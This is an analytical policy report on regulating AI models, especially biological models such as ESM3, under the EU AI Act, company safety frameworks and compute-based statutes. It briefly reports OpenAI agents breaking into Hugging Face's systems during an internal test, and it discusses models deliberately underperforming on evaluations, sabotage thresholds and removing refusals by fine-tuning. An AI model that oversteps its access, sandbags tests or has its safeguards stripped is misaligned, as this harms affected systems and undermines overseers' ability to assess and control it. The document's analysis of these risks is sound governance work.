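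Legislators may have mentioned biological sequences because they were thinking of a chatbot that had learned to read and write DNA as well as English, so the mention does not prove that they wanted to cover protein models. Such a chatbot would be general-purpose, and its biological skill would be a good reason to look at it more closely.

### Three sizes of ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest ESM3 model because anyone can download it. They mistakenly state that it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the 10^23 in the Commission's test for general-purpose models. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", and the supplement to the journal version, Hayes (2025), lists each size separately.

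| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 billion | 7.7 billion | 98.5 billion |
| Tokens processed in training | About 320 billion | About 550 billion | About 1.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.47 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compared with 10^23 FLOP | 37 times lower | 4 times lower | 11 times higher |
| Access | Open version for download | Online, through the developer | Online, through the developer |

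The supplement also lists a shorter run of the small model, with 6.72 × 10^20 FLOP, but its notes indicate that the open version came from the longer run. The figures in the table match the Commission's formula for dense models. For the small model, 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 320 billion tokens gives 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. A model of that size would have had to process about 127 trillion tokens to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 400 times as many as it did.

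The compute used to generate synthetic data may also count, but it is unlikely to bring the small model up to 10^23 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale generated about 91 billion tokens of synthetic protein sequences. At two operations per parameter for each token, this could have brought the small model to 10^23 FLOP only if the model that generated the sequences had more than 500 billion parameters.

The open ESM3 therefore fails both the compute and language parts of the Commission's test. It would have fallen below even the 10^22 threshold in the consultation draft. The large model fails only the language part. The Commission could not count the large model's compute toward the smaller open model, because EvolutionaryScale trained each size in a separate pre-training run.

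The difference in size also matters for the next legal condition, which requires a designated model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to high-impact capabilities. ESM3 cannot take the benchmarks that the Commission's experts proposed for testing this condition, because it cannot answer written questions. The Commission would have to compare it with other biological models, as point (d) of Annex XIII suggests by referring to thresholds for each modality.

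On that comparison, the large ESM3 model has a reasonable claim to be state of the art. In a test of difficult protein-design tasks reported in the Hayes supplement, it solved about 66% after further training, against 48% for RFdiffusion, an earlier specialist tool. The small model solved 19%. On a standard test of protein-shape prediction, the open version scored 0.80 out of 1, while AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, scored 0.90. The most easily obtained ESM3 model is thus well short of the state of the art.

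### The four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. They think the easiest in the short term is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 straight away. This needs no new law, but would probably be slow, as designations under similar powers have been. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves room for a broad reading, since it calls the 10^23 test "not an absolute rule". The legal risk is still high, because the provider could use the Commission's own guidelines against it in court.

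Designation would also have limited effect. Designating the large model could add evaluation and risk-assessment duties to the filtering that EvolutionaryScale already applies to online access. Designation of the open model would come more than two years after people began downloading it. EvolutionaryScale could also claim the Act's grace period until August 2027, because it released ESM3 before August 2025.

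Revising the guidelines would be faster. The Commission opened its consultation on them on 22 April 2025 and published the final version on 18 July. Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or accepting models that can do a wide range of tasks within one specialised field. The legal risk is moderate, because the guidelines do not bind the courts and cannot widen the Act's definition. Dropping the language requirement would also cover the weather model, so an exception for biology would be safer.

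Once the compute error is corrected, removing the language requirement would bring in the large ESM3, but the open version would still fall short of the compute threshold by a factor of 37. To cover the open version, the Commission would need to set a much lower threshold for biological models or drop it for them. Any model brought in would have only the basic duties until the Commission designated it. Those duties would still help with closed models, because they would give the Commission documentation to use in a designation.

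A surer remedy is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that fits the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not. Legislators would also have to amend Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of general-purpose models, and Article 55, whose duties apply only to providers of those models. A clear amendment would carry the least risk in court but depends most on politics. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months, but it mostly relaxed the rules. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* urges the EU to use the Act's periodic revisions to widen its coverage, and argues that the Omnibus moves in the opposite direction.

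Finally, the EU could use other laws. Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding biological models to the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and need a licence for export. They admit that this would do little about misuse inside the EU. It would also do little about ESM3, because an American company has already published its weights. They also mention the proposed European Biotech Act, which could include rules on risk assessment for biological tools. The Commission opened a consultation on the Act in August 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act*, and the Council received the proposal that December. A law written for biotechnology would avoid the argument over whether these models are general-purpose, but Parliament and the Council would have to agree on it.

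### The US threshold for biological models

The United States briefly had a rule that covered biological models whether or not they were general-purpose. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of certain models to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

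The large ESM3, which its developer controls, would have been above that threshold. So would ESMC 6B, a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters, whose training compute AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* gives as 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP. Both are far below the EU's compute presumption. The US rule would not have covered the open ESM3 either, which anyone can copy, because its training compute is far below 10^23 FLOP.

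The rule also applied only to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data." About 63% of the unique tokens in ESM3's training data represent sequences, and the rest represent structures and functions. A tool trained mainly on three-dimensional structures might have fallen outside the rule, and a chatbot trained on a large DNA database but even more ordinary text would have.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* finds that nothing equivalent for biosecurity replaced it. The EU could not simply copy the order's lower compute threshold for biology, because the AI Act's threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

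### The case against using the AI Act

Some researchers doubt that biological tools currently add much risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, concludes that the available scientific evidence does not support popular concerns about AI and biological threats, and calls for more rigorous ways to study these threats as capabilities grow. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues think a tool would add real risk only if it affected the whole chain of stages on its own.

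Qureshi and colleagues reply with a 2020 mathematical model by Sandberg and Nelson, in which making several stages easier raises the chance of overall success even if the other stages stay as hard as before. Suppose, for example, that each of seven independent stages succeeds 20% of the time. The chance of completing all seven is 0.2^7, or about 1 in 78,000. If a tool raises four of them to 30%, the chance becomes 0.3^4 × 0.2^3, or about 1 in 15,000, which is five times higher. The reply is sound, but it gives only the relative increase. If one of the remaining stages is almost impossible for most people, the absolute risk stays very small. Nobody in this exchange has measured the probabilities.

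Halstead is more worried and writes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots. Peppin and colleagues based their 2024 conclusion on the evidence at that time, so it does not show that later tools are safe. But the Commission would have to prove its case for a designation, so a lack of evidence would count against the Commission even if the risk were real. A court would be unlikely to accept ratings of four stages that were not based on measurements.

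EvolutionaryScale's precautions make the open model a poor test case. Before training it, the company removed 10.6 million sequences, made up of viral proteins and proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The Hayes supplement compares the open model with a model of the same size and compute trained without the filter. For viral proteins, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations was 0.28 without the filter and 0.17 with it, which is about the level of a simple method that uses no information about the protein family. For other proteins, the filter made little difference (0.46 without it and 0.45 with it). The Commission would have to check how well the protection lasts if someone trains the open model further.

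That comparison also shows why size and compute are weak criteria here. The two models had the same number of parameters and used the same compute, but different data gave them different abilities with viral proteins. Annex XIII covers data under point (b). NTI's *Risky Business* similarly recommends that policymakers consider the amount and kind of data used in biological design tools, and suggests restricting access to legitimate users.

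Any wider rule would also affect universities and small research groups. Qureshi and colleagues name RFdiffusion and ProtGPT2, both from academic teams, among the models their argument could extend to. Evaluations, incident reports and strong cybersecurity could cost such teams more than they can afford, and some might stop publishing their models. That would harm public health. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep used an earlier ESM model to flag all 16 COVID variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

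The Act already exempts some of this work because it excludes models made solely for scientific research. The American Conference Institute's *How Can Companies Tackle Europe's AI and Data Protection Rules?* reports one view that drug discovery probably qualifies, while research for commercial purposes may not. ESM3 would have difficulty claiming the exemption because its developer sells access to it and markets it for drug design. Individual designation would spare academic teams better than a broader definition of general-purpose models, because the Commission would decide which models to designate one by one.

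The strongest objection to using the AI Act is that biosecurity law could intervene at a better point. A protein design is harmless until someone makes the protein, which usually means ordering DNA from a company. Mandatory checks on those orders would work whichever model the customer had used, including a copy downloaded years earlier. The EU has relied on a voluntary industry scheme that, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, not all suppliers have joined. Until checks are compulsory, the EU lacks the better-suited law. After that, designation would add most for powerful biological models that providers host themselves, where they can still decide who gets access.

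## Which capability-based triggers exist or have been proposed outside the EU?

A capability trigger imposes duties when a model shows a specified ability, whatever its type or training compute. It can therefore cover biological models, most of which fall outside the AI Act because they are not general-purpose. The most developed examples are in AI companies' own safety frameworks. Legislators in the United States and South Korea have mostly relied on compute thresholds, sometimes combined with a revenue test. Some other designs let an official adjust the definition, and others apply the rules to the company that builds the models.

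### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which the company thinks a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has two levels, High for models that significantly increase an existing risk and Critical for models that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

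| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
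| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The definitions do not refer to compute or to rival models. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, so a model that reaches High stays there even as newer models improve. This fixed baseline avoids the main weakness of the AI Act's relative standard.

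Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance as warning signs. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, using the best available supporting software. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can decide whether the model has reached a capability level or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. OpenAI's management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks the case warrants them and can find suitable ones.

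OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High capability level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert views and test results only a few days old. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

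On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding and gave evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, with much less output, and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate work led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

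This is strong evidence of skill and suits the purpose better than any general benchmark. But the definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, while the expert work OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether the same ability would carry over to other systems. Its framework allows this because the scores only inform a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

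Because of the decision, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first offered the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

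It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was at Critical. OpenAI wrote the framework, judged its own model and decided when work could resume. It can argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by 28 August, but its 2025 framework sets out no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check this, and by Constantin's account the company was rewriting that framework in August.

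### Anthropic's thresholds and Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 covers models that can stand in for the few hundred leading specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to new weapons. With such a model, a well-funded team could design and use a weapon with effects at least as bad as COVID-19.

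The third threshold covers models that a company relies on so heavily, and gives so much access and autonomy, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had also kept below CB-2, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos. These weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts.

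Under CB-1, Anthropic must maintain protections such as filters that block dangerous requests and security controls against theft of the model's weights. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. It released Opus 5.5 with "expanded biological safeguards" that it had already given two earlier models, so it seems to have carried out much of this plan without finding that the model had reached CB-2.

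Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can demand an outside review. An outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic has both concluded that a model has crossed the research threshold and removed important information from the public version of its risk report.

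The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At CB-2, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers protect models against well-resourced attackers, but says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but without that commitment, crossing a threshold no longer guarantees the full response that Anthropic considers safe.

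Companies can also treat the same ability differently. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's cyber skills would not cross one because of those skills alone. Anthropic does test for them. It found that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the system card, saw no sign that the model could develop new offensive methods, and set a temporarily wider margin against attempts to get around its safeguards.

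Companies can change their thresholds quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in May it revised the definition of CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well have been an improvement, but a legislature would have had to debate it. Judgements about whether a model has reached a threshold are also becoming less certain. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

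### What the statutes use

Laws outside the EU mostly use compute to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. All developers of such models must publish certain information on release and report serious safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

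New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from these for more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law and adopted its $500 million revenue test for large developers.

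South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems trained with more than a level of cumulative compute that the government sets by decree. The decree sets this level at 10^26 FLOP and adds two conditions. The system must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. These conditions resemble capability or risk tests, but they only narrow the set of systems above the compute threshold, so a system below it is exempt from these duties however dangerous it is.

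| | Compute | Money | Capability or risk | Who can change the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | No effect on coverage | The legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for large developers | No effect on coverage | The legislature |
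| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | None for the safety duties | Can only narrow the coverage | The government, by decree, for the compute figure |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Above 10^26 operations at first | Training cost above $100 million | No effect on coverage | A state agency, from 2027, for the compute figure |

The California law addresses capability at a later stage. A large developer's published framework must explain the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law links to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The developer sets these thresholds itself.

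OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and a public summary of its safety framework for the EU's Code of Practice. It covers the models that fall under those two laws and divides several of their risks into three tiers. The top tier for cyberattacks uses nearly the same wording as Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A state inspector could check whether OpenAI followed its own definitions, but would have no legal definition of dangerous capability to compare them with.

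### Letting an official move the line

None of these laws lets an official subject a single named model to the duties, as the European Commission can. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only legislators can make them. The South Korean government, however, can replace the compute threshold without a new act. It could lower the threshold to cover a particular model, but the duties would then also apply to every other model above the new threshold that met the two extra conditions.

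SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have given an agency similar power from 2027. The agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million cost test would have remained, so cheaper models would still have been exempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it targeted, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold. SB 53 mainly requires transparency and includes no power to order a shutdown, so a poorly aimed threshold harms developers less, but the law still misses the same small models.

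Anthropic's policy includes a broader proposal for third parties to determine which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. Anthropic would prefer this to happen under internationally harmonised national regulation, with an effort to spare smaller companies. The proposal would give an outside body the final say, which companies now have. The policy does not specify how that body would identify developers it did not already know about.

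### Rules for the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, proposes regulating companies that spend a large amount on AI research and development, for instance $1 billion a year. The legal duties would apply to how these companies manage risk across all their work.

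They argue that a rule based on one model's compute becomes outdated when developers find new ways of improving models, whereas frontier companies are few, well known and unlikely to hide their size. They also argue that many risks come from how a company works, including its security and what it does with models before release. Events in 2026 support this. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking an internal test, and two of Anthropic's four thresholds mainly concern a company's own use of its models. A rule that applies only once a model is released would come too late for these risks.

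The proposal's weakness is that a small company may develop a model with dangerous capabilities. California's expert working group on frontier AI warned in June 2025 that general measures of company size could miss young firms with capable models. Chinese developers near the frontier spend far less than Anthropic, so the cut-off would have to be quite low to include them. That would also cover many large firms that use AI in ordinary products and pose little risk.

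Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that small firms usually follow the leaders, so regulators who supervise the leaders would learn of a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap to develop. This is plausible for abilities that spread through distillation, but less convincing for a specialised laboratory with no competitors at the frontier.

SB 53 uses compute to determine whether a company is covered and revenue to determine how much it must do. This protects small developers from the heavier duties but brings in no model that compute alone would miss. For company size to bring in such models, a law would have to treat it as an alternative to compute.

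### The circularity of capability triggers

Under a capability trigger, someone must test a model to find out whether the rule covers it. If the duty to test applies only to covered models, a developer that has not tested its model can claim to have no duty. A compute rule avoids this problem because a developer knows its compute before training ends.

OpenAI's framework is circular in this way. It covers any deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, so someone must guess at the model's ability before testing it. Its examples include distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which OpenAI can recognise only by testing the models. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. This works tolerably inside one company that tests all its important models anyway, but a law could not rely on the same goodwill from a developer that had never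 measured dangerous abilities and would prefer not to find any.

Developers also save effort by comparing a model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 partly on the basis that it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests, and that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds. This approach is sensible when two models come from the same developer and have similar skills, but riskier for a model that is weak in general and strong in one field.

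In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler propose using compute as a first filter. Models above the threshold would be subject to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results would help decide what safeguards they need. Compute suits this first step because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it early and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler do not claim that compute measures risk, and they advise regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

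A two-stage rule that tests only models above a compute threshold cannot find dangerous models below it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 dangerous models appear in a year, 12 of them are above the threshold, and tests detect 90% of the dangerous models they are run on. The rule would find about 11. Perfect tests would raise this only to 12, because the other eight would never be tested. If regulators instead lowered the threshold so that 18 of the 20 were tested, the same imperfect tests would find about 16, but evaluators would also have to examine many more harmless models.

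Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are a poor filter and getting worse, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. She is most critical of fixed thresholds. She recommends thresholds that adjust to the models developers are building, and indices that combine compute with other measures of risk.

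DeepSeek-R1, which appeared six months after her paper, was a clear example of what she described. OpenAI conceded part of the point in its 2025 framework, crediting reasoning advances with unlocking "new capabilities without as much training". But a threshold that regulators raised as the largest models grew would not have caught R1 either, because R1 would have been even further below it. An index that included test results could have caught R1, but only after someone had run the tests, which brings back the circularity that Heim and Koessler were trying to avoid.

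Hooker does not want regulators to ignore compute, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute alone is not enough, so they disagree less than it seems. The open question is what else could serve as a first filter. The candidates are facts that a developer knows before testing, such as whether it trained the model on a stronger model's output, whether the training data include dangerous biology, or how much it spends on AI. Each would catch different models that a compute threshold misses. New York's 2025 bill used the first of these, and the revoked US order on AI came close to the second.

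A filter of this kind also has to work early. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling pushed a model over a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict it. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with Astra, concluding only after the model existed that it could not rule out Critical capability.

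When test results are doubtful, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, whereas the European Commission bears it in a designation. If a model deliberately performs badly in tests, OpenAI would either change the tests to overcome this or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. A legislator could adopt this cautious approach, but it would still apply only to models that someone had examined.

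### Three missed models under each design

An efficient open-weight model, a fine-tuned derivative and a biological model show how much depends on the first step.

| | Developers' frameworks | Statutes based on compute | Discretion to move the line | Rules for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient open-weight model, such as R1 | Only if its developer has adopted one | No | Only if the official can go far below 10^26 FLOP | Only if its developer is large enough |
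| Fine-tuned derivative | The original developer may test for it in advance | Usually no | Possible on paper, but the modifier may be hard to find | Rarely, since most modifiers are small |
| Biological model, such as ESM3 | Only if its developer has adopted one | No | Depends on whether the law covers specialised models | Rarely, since most developers are small |

DeepSeek's R1 used less than 5% of the compute needed to meet the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea, and is further from them than from the EU's. A framework like OpenAI's could have covered R1 if DeepSeek had adopted one and the model had reached a dangerous ability. R1's general benchmark scores do not establish that it had. Matching o1 in mathematics would not have counted toward OpenAI's High or Critical levels.

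A model outside every framework, such as an open-weight model, could also lead to weaker safeguards on models that a framework covers. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

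The best time to assess a model's possible derivatives is before the original developer releases the weights. OpenAI counts such a release as a new deployment that may need testing, and suggests in its framework that testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would. It did similar testing before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. It trained a version to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that even this version did not reach its framework's High capability threshold. This method gives evidence about derivatives that nobody has made yet, although another team might find a better way to train them.

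A framework does not bind people who modify the model after release, and California's law does little more to constrain them. The law counts the compute of the original training run when determining whether a model is covered, but it applies only to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Someone who removes a frontier model's refusals using little compute would not qualify. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That threshold is lower than the one for training a model from scratch, but still far beyond what most modifiers would reach.

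The large ESM3 model used about 1% of the compute threshold in the three current laws. It would also be hard to cover under California's law, which requires a foundation model to produce general output and adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons thresholds do not require generality. OpenAI's definition of Critical even includes a model connected to laboratory equipment, which fits a specialised design tool better than a chatbot. But the developer of such a tool may be a university team with no safety framework, evaluation budget or Safety Advisory Group. A regulator applying the companies' definitions to biological models would have to choose which teams to test, and the kind of data they train on would be a more useful starting point than compute or revenue.
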